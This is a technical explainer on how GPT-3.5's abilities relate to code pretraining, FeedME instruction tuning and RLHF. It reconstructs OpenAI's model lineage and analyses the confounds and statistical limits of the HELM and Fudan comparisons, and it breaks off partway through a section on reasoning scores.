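# Where GPT-3.5's abilities came from: code pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF

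## Which GPT models were compared, and how was each one trained?

GPT-3.5 is a series of large language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, including the model behind the first ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. OpenAI developed the series from GPT-3, which it presented in 2020. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it also built Codex, a line of models for writing computer code, and InstructGPT, a line for following written instructions.

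When ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, it seemed far more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020. It answered questions directly, kept up a conversation, and wrote and debugged code, whereas GPT-3 had usually needed a carefully written prompt to do these things. It was hard to find out what had changed in between, because OpenAI had published papers on GPT-3, Codex and InstructGPT but none on GPT-3.5. The week after the launch, the trade publication AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before. The only detail it could add was OpenAI's description of GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

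Outside researchers saw three likely sources for the new abilities: source code in the training data, supervised training on instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They could not inspect the models, but they could send them text through OpenAI's API, a paid interface for programmers, which still offered several older models related to ChatGPT. They tried to match abilities to training steps by comparing models with different training histories, so they first needed to know how each model had been trained.

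### Pretraining and prompting

Every model in the family began with next-token pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to each possible next one. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model trained only this way is called a base model. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, or parameters, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that it was trained on 300 billion tokens. Code pretraining is the same procedure on a corpus with a substantial share of source code.

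A base model continues documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Users work around this by writing the prompt differently. In zero-shot prompting they give an instruction without worked examples, while in few-shot prompting they put some solved examples before the new problem. The GPT-3 researchers typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the context window, which is the maximum stretch of text the model can take in at once. Later studies often used five or fewer.

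In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The word "learning" may overstate what happens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to activate knowledge that the model picked up in pretraining. On that view, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out. Researchers call it elicitation when they use prompting or light tuning to get a model to show an ability it already has.

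Eliciting a chain of thought matters especially for arithmetic and logic. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model might be asked how many pens are left if three boxes held eight each and five pens are missing. To answer at once, it has to reach 19 in one step. If it first writes that three times eight is 24, it can use that result in its next prediction. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that users can elicit these steps with few-shot examples that spell out their reasoning, or zero-shot, by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

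### The three stages of InstructGPT

Instruction tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. It is supervised training on instructions paired with good answers, which is technically more next-token training on a small, hand-picked set of texts. RLHF goes further and trains the model to get high scores from a second model that predicts human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI combined instruction tuning and RLHF. OpenAI started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors as labelers after a screening test.

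In the first stage, labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, going through the data 16 times. Most of the project's prompts came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Labelers had to write the prompts for the very first of those models, because people rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3.

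For the second stage the team collected rankings. A labeler saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and put them in order of quality, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, for 33,000 prompts. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The difference between two such numbers stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other:

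P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the pairs, which raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's.

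In the third stage the model practiced against this score. It received one of 31,000 customer prompts, with no human answer attached, and wrote a response. The reward model graded the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the weights so that highly graded responses became more likely. A model that chases a score without restraint will find text that the reward model overrates, so the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model of stage one. The quantity to maximize was

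r(x, y) − β · log(p(y given x) / q(y given x))

where p is the probability that the model in training assigns to its response, q is the probability that the stage-one model assigns to the same response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For the version that the paper calls InstructGPT, the team also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this stage, to protect the model's scores on standard language tests.

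PPO took much more compute than supervised tuning. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised tuning and 60 for PPO with the pretraining mix (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second). These figures don't include the labelers' pay. Pretraining a model of this size takes far more compute than either stage.

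Ouyang and colleagues classified 45.6% of the reward model's prompts as requests to generate text and 11.2% as brainstorming, compared with 12.4% as open question answering and 3.5% as classification. Over 96% of the tuning dataset was English, and instructions about code were very rare. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model was trained on fairly noisy judgments.

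### How OpenAI trained Codex

Codex belongs to the other line of models developed from GPT-3. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues collected 54 million public software repositories in May 2020 from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The repositories held 179 gigabytes of unique files in the programming language Python, each smaller than a megabyte. After the team removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines, or contained few letters or digits, 159 gigabytes remained.

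They then took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and continued next-token training on this code for 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3 had seen. To their surprise, starting from GPT-3 gave no better final results than starting from scratch, perhaps because the code dataset was so large. But training converged faster, so they kept starting from GPT-3. They also added special tokens for runs of blank space, which matter in Python. This let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

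The models that customers could use were related to these research models but not identical to them. Chen and colleagues state that GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, ran on a distinct production version of Codex. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) reports that by late 2021 the API offered two sizes, Cushman and Davinci. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) infers from Codex's good results in other programming languages that the production training data may have included more than Python. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a multi-language benchmark, describes the later code-davinci-002 as trained on several programming languages and adds that the model's training set and size are not public.

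### FeedME and the model index

text-davinci-002 was neither built on GPT-3 nor trained with RLHF. Through most of 2022, though, anyone who read the InstructGPT paper and then opened the API would have assumed it was both, because the paper described RLHF on GPT-3 and the API sold text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under the InstructGPT label.

The error about the training method came out first. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects a claim that its writer had repeated for months without being contradicted, that odd behavior in text-davinci-002 came from RLHF. OpenAI had already given a public hint in a sidenote to its blog post on InstructGPT. It mentioned there that the deployed models used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", and promised a publication on it.

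Around the time of the ChatGPT launch, OpenAI published a documentation page called "Model index for researchers", which named the training method and, for the first time, the parent model. The page is now offline, but an archived copy survives and several papers recorded its contents. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University, 2023) gives the fullest account and includes a family tree based on the index. It shows text-davinci-001 descending from davinci, the largest GPT-3. Its apparent successor, text-davinci-002, descends from code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had presented as a tool for programmers but which turned out to be the base of the whole GPT-3.5 series. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), citing the index as of 15 January 2023, gives the same line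 of descent, from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003.

Outsiders who had earlier compared text-davinci-002 with davinci and credited the difference to instruction tuning did not know that text-davinci-002 had also been trained on much more code. Their comparisons therefore could not separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effect of code training.

The index listed FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", as the tuning method for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. FeedME is supervised training on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. InstructGPT's labelers routinely rated answers on such a scale, so OpenAI already had suitable material. FeedME needs no reward model and no PPO. It discards an answer rated 6, whereas RLHF also uses bad answers, by training the reward model to score them low.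 For text-davinci-003, Ye and colleagues list PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

The two methods are less distinct than their names suggest. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, which models had written the top-rated answers. Leike replied that it was "a mix of previously trained models", with very few samples from base models, if any. If some of those were RLHF models, FeedME may have trained new models to imitate their behavior. Researchers outside OpenAI could only approximate FeedME. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an academic testbed for methods that learn from human feedback, includes a "binary" version that uses comparisons between two answers.

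### The family tree

The table lists the models relevant to the comparisons. Each gap in the last column may hide a confound, meaning a second difference between two models that could explain a result just as well as the difference being studied.

| Model | Date | Parent | Training method | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | None | Next-token pretraining on internet text; 175 billion parameters | Exact contents of the corpus |
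| Codex, 12 billion parameters | July 2021 | A GPT model of the same size | 100 billion further tokens, on Python code | How far the production versions differ from it |
| code-cushman-001 | 2021 | A smaller GPT-3 model | Code training; 12 billion parameters | Exact relation to the Codex of the paper |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Before text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised tuning on human demonstrations | Tuning data |
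| text-davinci-001 | By early 2022 | davinci | FeedME | Tuning data; which models wrote the samples |
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | "Descendant" of GPT-3 | Next-token training on text and billions of lines of code | Size; amount and mix of data; whether it started from davinci's weights |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME | Size; tuning data |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | PPO on a reward model | Size; data; which weights PPO started from |
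| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | An unnamed GPT-3.5 model | Supervised tuning on dialogues, then PPO | Parent; size |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | text-davinci-003, according to Ye and colleagues | Further tuning for chat | Size; method in detail |

The evidence for some entries in the table is thin. The March 2022 date comes from *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023), which mislabels that month's text model as text-davinci-003. The parent listed for code-cushman-001 is partly inferred. Ye and colleagues place the model under davinci, but it has 12 billion parameters, so it cannot be a further-trained copy of davinci, which has 175 billion. The Codex paper also refers to GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters.

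The step from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002 is the largest gap in what is known about how these models were trained. Ye and colleagues drew it as a dashed arrow in their family tree because OpenAI's documentation did not explain how the training of the two series differed. Code is the most discussed difference, but the newer model may also have seen more text, or text that was more recent or better filtered. According to the index, even engines with the same training method might have had different training data.

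The models' sizes are also unknown. For Stanford University's HELM benchmark, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI to confirm the training procedures, release dates and sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, but received no formal confirmation. Their paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore lists the sizes of text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 as "Unknown". *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (2023) also found no parameter count for text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003.

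*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) compared the capacity of Codex and davinci indirectly, by measuring each model's average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. Codex had a loss of 0.46 on Python files and 2.71 on Wikipedia pages, while davinci had 0.63 and 2.25. Because each model did better on one kind of text and both were well ahead of the much smaller curie, the paper concluded that their capacity was comparable. This is a reasonable rough check, but loss depends on training as well as size, so a smaller model with more training could produce similar numbers.

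OpenAI (2022) reports that it trained ChatGPT with the methods of InstructGPT but changed the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with the help of model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from chats with the bot, and OpenAI ran several rounds of PPO. The company disclosed only that the starting model was from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022.

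From March 2023, most people used the gpt-3.5-turbo version, according to *Can OpenSource beat ChatGPT?* (2024). Ye and colleagues describe it as text-davinci-003 optimized for chat, at a tenth of the price, and suspect that it is smaller. Most related models have been retired, but OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists it as a legacy model still available in the API, with knowledge up to September 2021.

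Anyone rerunning the old experiments could confuse text-davinci-002 with davinci-002, a different model that has also been available through the API. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, davinci-002 is a later replacement for the GPT-3 base models and was not trained to follow instructions.

### How HELM and the Fudan study tested them

Two large comparisons supply much of the evidence on these models, and their designs differ in ways that matter for what each can contribute.

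HELM appeared in November 2022. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organizations, including ten OpenAI models, because earlier papers had tested different models on different datasets with different prompts. They built the benchmark around scenarios, each a combination of a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about a story in English. For the 16 core scenarios, they measured up to seven things: accuracy, robustness to changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity, speed, and whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. Another 26 scenarios targeted particular skills and risks, and these included the reasoning tests, such as school mathematics, logic puzzles and programming.

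Every model got the same simple, generically worded prompts. If the task allowed examples, the prompt included up to five, which stayed the same for every test question in a run. This resembles real use, where a person reuses the same few examples, but it makes scores depend on which examples are chosen. The team therefore repeated each experiment three times with different examples, on up to 1,000 test questions each time. They largely left more elaborate prompting, such as chain of thought, to future work.

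HELM includes davinci, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 but neither text-davinci-001 nor text-davinci-003, so it has no pair of davinci models that differ mainly in RLHF. HELM ran the two Codex models only on the reasoning tests, so it has no score on the 16 core scenarios for code-davinci-002, the model from which text-davinci-002 was derived. HELM also lists text-davinci-002 under "text" and code-davinci-002 under "code", so comparing those two groups means comparing a code-trained model with its own derivative.

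The Fudan study of March 2023, by Ye and colleagues, covers the series of models more evenly. It compares six: davinci, text-davinci-001, code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Ye and colleagues tested them on nine language-understanding tasks using 21 datasets, mostly in English and some in Chinese. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a review, finding the answer to a question in a passage, picking out names, labeling parts of speech, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. None of the tasks tested mathematics or programming, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of reasoning that people most often credited to code training.

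The team tested the models with zero, one and three examples in the prompt. The zero-shot condition is useful because instruction tuning should matter most there. For each dataset, they tried many prompts and kept the three that performed best. They also used TextFlint, a tool that alters test sentences in controlled ways, to check whether the models performed as well on the altered sentences.

The comparison's weak point is the number of questions. Ye and colleagues tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on just 100 questions per dataset, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and the two newest models on the full datasets, one of which has more than 15,000. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 questions can vary by chance by about six points in either direction (a 95% interval), compared with about two points on 1,000 questions. A five-point gap between code-davinci-002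 and text-davinci-002 on a single dataset could therefore be noise, which matters because this is the pair that allows a base model to be compared with its instruction-tuned version.

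## How were the abilities traced, and what can such a comparison prove?

On 11 December 2022, eleven days after ChatGPT launched, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published a long online analysis of where its abilities came from. They did the work at the Allen Institute for AI, started writing three days before publication, and kept correcting the text until May 2023. They wanted to give people outside OpenAI a roadmap for reproducing GPT-3.5.

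The researchers went down the family tree one step at a time, comparing each model with the one before it and crediting any new ability to the training OpenAI had done in between. For example, davinci often responded to an instruction with related but useless text, while models that OpenAI had tuned on instructions gave reasonable answers, so the researchers credited instruction following to instruction tuning. They took most of their evidence from published papers and, for the newest models, from the impressions of people who had used them.

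### Which ability they credited to which step

Yao Fu and his colleagues credited pretraining with what davinci could already do in 2020: write fluent text, recall facts and common sense, and learn a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The model learned to write fluently by practising next-token prediction, and the facts can only have come from the training corpus. Fu's team thought the 175 billion parameters stored those facts, because the HELM team had found that scores on knowledge-heavy tasks rose with model size. They guessed that in-context learning may come from examples of the same task following one another in the pretraining data, but they called its source "still elusive".

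In their view, instruction tuning taught the models to follow instructions, including kinds that were absent from the tuning data. Research from outside OpenAI supported the claim about new kinds of instructions, since the papers on T0, Flan and Flan-PaLM found that models tuned on enough different types of instructions could also follow types they had not been tuned on.

To trace the effects of RLHF, Fu and colleagues compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. text-davinci-003 usually wrote longer answers than text-davinci-002, and ChatGPT was so wordy that users who wanted one sentence had to ask for it. ChatGPT also gave balanced answers on political questions, turned down improper requests (with help from a separate content filter), and declined to answer questions about events after June 2021. This last behavior surprised the researchers most. OpenAI had used human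 feedback to make answers more acceptable to people, but the training also seemed to have taught the model to recognize questions outside its knowledge.

"How does GPT Obtain its Ability?" acknowledges that its evidence on RLHF was weak. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were less than a month old, and ChatGPT was not available through the API, so hardly anyone had tested them systematically. ChatGPT had also undergone supervised training on dialogues before RLHF, so even a well-measured difference between it and text-davinci-002 would have had at least two possible causes.

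### The case for code as the source of reasoning

The boldest claim in "How does GPT Obtain its Ability?" is that chain-of-thought reasoning, the ability to reason through intermediate steps, was likely "a magical side product of training on code". The argument was largely by elimination. davinci had no code training and could not reason this way. text-davinci-001 had instruction tuning and, according to the first version of the analysis, could not either. code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 both could, and both had code training. This seemed to rule out instruction tuning as the source and left code training as the main candidate.

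They had some supporting evidence as well. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, could reason in steps, and they put the share of code in its training data at 5% (8% in another passage). The HELM results showed strong reasoning in models trained on code, including the fairly small code-cushman-001. In their own experiments, code-davinci-002 had achieved the best results at the time on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, when the prompt contained examples with long reasoning chains. They also found the link intuitive, since a program solves a task step by step, much as a person does. Peter Liu of Google Brain suggested to them that training on code might help a model keep track of distant text, because a closing bracket or a function call can depend on something many lines earlier.

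One step in the elimination argument was wrong. Denny Zhou of Google Brain pointed out that text-davinci-001 could do chain-of-thought reasoning, but much worse than the later models. A bilingual edition, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* (2022), shows the original wording next to the correction.

This correction weakens the contrast between the two generations of models. If text-davinci-001 had lacked the ability completely, something in the next generation must have introduced it, and code would have been a natural candidate. But if text-davinci-001 had the ability in a weak form, the researchers had only a difference in degree to explain, which could have many causes in a generally better model. Another edit weakens the contrast further. The bilingual edition describes the earlier generation's text models as trained mainly on text, "but still a mixture of text and code", although it elsewhere calls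 the first GPT-3 untrained on code.

The researchers' estimate of how much code was in the training data is also shaky. They divided the 159 gigabytes of code in the Codex paper by the 570 gigabytes of GPT-3's training data and got 28%. But the 570 gigabytes cover only GPT-3's filtered web pages, which supplied about 60% of its training mix. The 159 gigabytes were used to train the 2021 research version of Codex, and OpenAI never published the share of code in code-davinci-002's training data.

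In a list of questions and answers at the end of their article, Fu and colleagues graded their main claims on their own scale of evidence. A "conclusion" had a lot of evidence, a "hypothesis" had some positive evidence that was not strong enough, and an "educated guess" had no hard evidence but a few signs in its favor. They graded the claim that tuning on many instructions helps with unseen tasks as a conclusion, citing at least four papers. They graded the claim that complex reasoning comes from code as a hypothesis that they "tend to believe", and the claim that GPT-3.5 grew out of some large model other than davinci as an educated guess.

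The analysis gave a higher grade, "strong hypothesis", to the idea that tuning only unlocks abilities a base model already has, mainly because the tuning datasets were so small. It explicitly warned that all its observations about code were correlations, with "no hard evidence" that code was the cause. Citing it as proof that code teaches reasoning therefore overstates its findings.

### What else changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

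To show that code caused the better reasoning, researchers would need two models that differ only in code. They would train both at the same size, on the same number of tokens and with the same software, and put code into the training data of just one. Later researchers ran experiments of this kind on smaller models. With OpenAI's models, the only available comparison was this one:

score of code-davinci-002 − score of davinci = effect of code + effect of all other changes + chance

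A single measured difference cannot be split into these parts unless the other changes are known to be small, and here several of them were probably large.

The training text was newer. GPT-3's web pages dated from 2016 to 2019, whereas the training data for code-davinci-002 ran into 2021.

The context window of code-davinci-002 was also longer. It held 8,001 tokens, according to *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a copy of OpenAI's model table from mid-2023, while davinci's held 2,048. Fu and colleagues saw this as a sign that OpenAI had not simply trained davinci further. GPT models of that time learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the context window, so a model trained on 2,048 positions had none for position 2,049. Extending the window of a finished model was difficult and could seriously harm its performance, so a new model seemed more likely.

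Three months later, OpenAI provided better evidence for this guess when it announced its next model in *GPT-4* (2023). The company wrote that over two years it had rebuilt its entire deep learning stack and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud service Azure. It had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run" of this system, and had found and fixed some bugs. The date fits code-davinci-002, which appeared in March 2022. OpenAI did not say which model the test run had produced, but a run meant to test a whole training system sounds like pretraining from scratch. If so, the differences between the two base models include almost everything OpenAI learned between 2020 and 2022.

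A new supercomputer also makes a larger training run likely. *Compute-intensive models*, a table that appears to come from the research group Epoch AI, lists 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for training GPT-3 and 2.58 × 10²⁴ for GPT-3.5, about eight times as many. The GPT-3 figure comes from OpenAI's paper and agrees with a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³). By the same rule, if GPT-3.5 also had 175 billion parameters, its compute figure would mean about 2.5 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion.

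The GPT-3.5 figure is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers often do not report compute straightforwardly, so the group has to estimate it and records its confidence. The table labels the GPT-3.5 figure "Speculative". The GPT-4 figure has the same label, with a 90% interval from about 0.4 to 2.1 times the central estimate. If the GPT-3.5 estimate is off by similar factors, OpenAI used between three and seventeen times as much compute for GPT-3.5 as for GPT-3, and even three times as much would be a serious confound.

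Extra compute could produce gains that look like the effect of code. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares performance on various tasks with pretraining loss. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. The threshold was the same for each of these tasks, and the pattern remained under scoring methods that give partial credit. More compute normally lowers the loss, so a model could cross such a threshold and suddenly seem able to reason, whether or not its training data contained more code.

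The comparison with PaLM has the same weakness. *Compute-intensive models* estimates that PaLM's training took 2.53 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly the estimate for GPT-3.5. So the two large models that Fu and colleagues cited as code-trained reasoners probably each used about eight times as much compute as davinci, the model that supposedly could not reason. code-cushman-001 is better evidence that training on code improves reasoning. With only 12 billion parameters, it almost certainly took far less compute than davinci, so a bigger training run cannot explain its reasoning scores on HELM.

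Fu and colleagues saw that they could not separate the effects of the two kinds of training with their models, and they proposed another comparison, between code-cushman-001, Google's T5 and its instruction-tuned version Flan-T5, all with 11 or 12 billion parameters. T5 and Flan-T5 make a good pair for studying instruction tuning because Flan-T5 is T5 after further training. But T5 and code-cushman-001 differ in much more than code. Google trained T5 to fill in missing parts of a text, and used a different network design and a different selection of web pages from OpenAI's. A difference in performance between these two models would be no easier to interpret than the one between davinci and code-davinci-002.

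### Why the tuning steps are easier to interpret

The comparison between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 is much cleaner because the two models share their pretraining, including any code or extra compute that went into it.

Tuning also added very little compute. In the InstructGPT project, supervised tuning of the largest model took about 0.13% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain it. If FeedME was on a similar scale, longer training alone is unlikely to explain any gain or loss in text-davinci-002's performance.

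| Step | Change under study | Other known or likely differences |
|---|---|---|
| davinci to text-davinci-001 | FeedME | Contents of the tuning data |
| davinci to code-davinci-002 | More code | Newer text, longer context, several times the compute, a rebuilt training system |
| code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 | FeedME | Contents of the tuning data, shorter context |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | PPO on a reward model | Contents of the tuning data, possibly different starting weights |

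Even the cleaner step leaves some uncertainty. The context window shrank from 8,001 tokens to 4,097, which could matter for prompts with many long examples but hardly for short questions. Code-davinci-002 may also have been tuned already. Fu and colleagues called it the base model, following OpenAI's documentation, but elsewhere thought it "very likely" that OpenAI had tuned it on instructions as well. If so, comparing it with text-davinci-002 would show only what a further round of tuning added and would understate the full effect of tuning.

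The comparison also measures FeedME as OpenAI applied it to this particular base model. The same tuning might have done less for a weaker model. Four of the models happen to form a rough two-by-two experiment that can address this: davinci and code-davinci-002 are two different bases, and text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 are what FeedME made of them. Researchers can work out

(text-davinci-002 − code-davinci-002) − (text-davinci-001 − davinci)

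for any test. A result near zero would mean that tuning helped both bases equally. A clearly positive result would mean that tuning achieved more with the newer base, for instance because it could bring out abilities that davinci did not have. Ye and colleagues tested all four models, so their data allow this calculation. The calculation has two limits. OpenAI may have improved its tuning data between the two FeedME models, and the result cannot show whether the newer base owed its advantage to code.

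### Prompts, leaked questions and chance

Even when two models differ in training in one clear way, the difference in their scores can mislead, partly because it can depend on the prompt. Fu and colleagues report that code-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-002 when the prompt contained examples and worse when it did not, so tuning appeared to help only when the prompt had no examples.

OpenAI noted that even GPT-4's base model needed careful prompting to get it to answer exam questions. So the claim that davinci "cannot" do chain of thought strictly means that nobody had found a prompt that made it work well.

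Trying many prompts and reporting only the best can introduce a subtler error. Ye and colleagues did this, keeping the top three for each dataset. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 85%, and the team ranks them by their scores on the same 100 questions it reports. Some prompts will score higher by luck, and if their errors were independent, the average of the best three would be almost four points too high. On 1,000 questions, it would be only about one point too high. The real inflation should be smaller, because a hard question is hard under every prompt. But it would favor the two base models, which the team tested on fewer questions.

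Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, could also have raised some scores. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer. This matters for the comparison because the newer models could have been trained on more of the test questions. MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, came out in September 2020, after GPT-3's web pages were collected but early enough to be in a corpus that ran into 2021. GSM8K is less likely to be contaminated because it came out in October 2021.

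Code training may have made contamination worse, since researchers often publish their test sets on GitHub, the site that supplied the code for Codex. If code-davinci-002 was trained on test questions from GitHub, its scores would have risen without any improvement in its reasoning, and the gain would have looked like an effect of code. There is no evidence that this happened on a large scale, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not released the training data of either model. When OpenAI checked GPT-4, it found that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in the training data, though it considered the results representative.

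Chance affects the scores as well, and a standard formula gives the size of its effect. If a model's true accuracy is p and it answers n questions, its score will fall within the following margin of p about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The Fudan study tested code-davinci-002 on 100 questions per dataset. At 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or 7 percentage points, so a model whose true accuracy is 85% could easily score 79% or 91%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,225 questions.

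The difference between two models' scores is subject to the sampling error in both. If code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 both had a true accuracy of 85%, and one was tested on 100 questions and the other on 1,000, their scores could differ by a little over 7 points by chance. With 100 questions each, as for davinci and code-davinci-002, the difference could be almost 10 points. Using the same questions for both models would narrow these margins somewhat, because an unusually easy or hard set would shift both scores in the same direction.

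Sampling error is much smaller for averages. Over all 21 datasets, code-davinci-002 answered about 2,100 questions, and if its accuracy were near 85% throughout, the margin on its average score would be about 1.5 points. The study can therefore support overall comparisons of the models, but it is much less reliable on single datasets, where about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models will exceed the 95% margin by chance.

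### The models are no longer available

It is too late to fix this by running more questions, because the models have been retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, shows that on 20 March 2023 the company gave three days' notice that it would shut down code-davinci-002 and code-cushman-001. It must have kept code-davinci-002 running for at least some users, because a later notice included it among the models to shut down on 4 January 2024. OpenAI retired davinci, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 the same day. Microsoft had offered copies through its own cloud, and its *Legacy models* gives 14 June 2024 as the retirement date for davinci there.

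gpt-3.5-turbo lasted longest. OpenAI set its shutdown for 23 October 2026, so the company's GPT-3.5 Turbo page, which describes the model as still available, is out of date. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI no longer had any GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 model on its list of upcoming shutdowns. It sometimes arranges dedicated capacity for customers who need a retired model, but none of the models in the family tree still accepts requests through the standard API.

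OpenAI's suggested replacements could not substitute for the original models in research because they were new models with their own training histories. In *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023), OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of the three text-davinci models, and davinci-002 replaced davinci. OpenAI has since scheduled both replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

In a 2024 forum thread, *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, a researcher wanted to compare the grammar of several generations of models, including davinci-002. One person who tried to help tested text-davinci-002 by mistake and got an error. The researcher eventually got davinci-002 to work, found most of its output unusable, and decided to study only newer models.

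Researchers can now study the original models only through stored results. The HELM team published its prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can still score the answers of davinci and text-davinci-002 in a new way. But researchers cannot try a better prompt or give code-davinci-002 the other 900 questions.

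## Did the code-trained GPT models reason better than the others?

In 2022 tests where the prompt contained worked examples, code-davinci-002 usually reasoned best among OpenAI's models. It scored far above davinci and also beat text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made by tuning code-davinci-002. But OpenAI's earlier code models reasoned much worse, and davinci could already solve some problems in steps, so training on code cannot fully explain code-davinci-002's reasoning ability.

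### Scores on HELM's reasoning tests

The gap is easy to see on GSM8K, the set of school math problems. *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of working out how many pounds of insects a flock of ten ducks needs per day if each duck eats 3.5 pounds a week. A solver has to find the weekly total of 35 pounds and divide it by seven. Children aged 9 to 12 get about 60% of the problems right.

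In HELM, code-davinci-002 solved 52.1% of them and text-davinci-002 solved 35.0%. No other model got above 16%. HELM also includes artificial puzzles, some in abstract symbols and some in plain English, and a test called Dyck, in which a model has to close a series of nested brackets in the right order. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | Other models |
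|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.1 | 35.0 | 16 at most |
| Puzzles in symbols | 55.0 | 47.3 | 40 at most |
| Puzzles in English | 72.7 or 67.3 | 65.1 | 29.4 for the next-best text model |
| Dyck | 80.2 | 59.4 | 78.4 for the best |

Liang and colleagues report two scores for code-davinci-002 on the English puzzles, 72.7% in their summary of findings and 67.3% in the detailed results, and do not explain the difference. The first score puts it 7.6 points ahead of text-davinci-002, and the second 2.2 points ahead. On 1,000 questions, two equally good models could differ by about four points by chance, so the smaller lead would mean little, while the larger would be hard to dismiss.

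TNLG v2, a general text model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, came second on Dyck. This is surprising if models learn to match brackets from code, which is full of them.

The GSM8K scores are especially useful for tracing abilities, because they divide the path from davinci to text-davinci-002 into two steps with opposite effects:

davinci (16% at most) to code-davinci-002 (52.1%): a gain of at least 36 points

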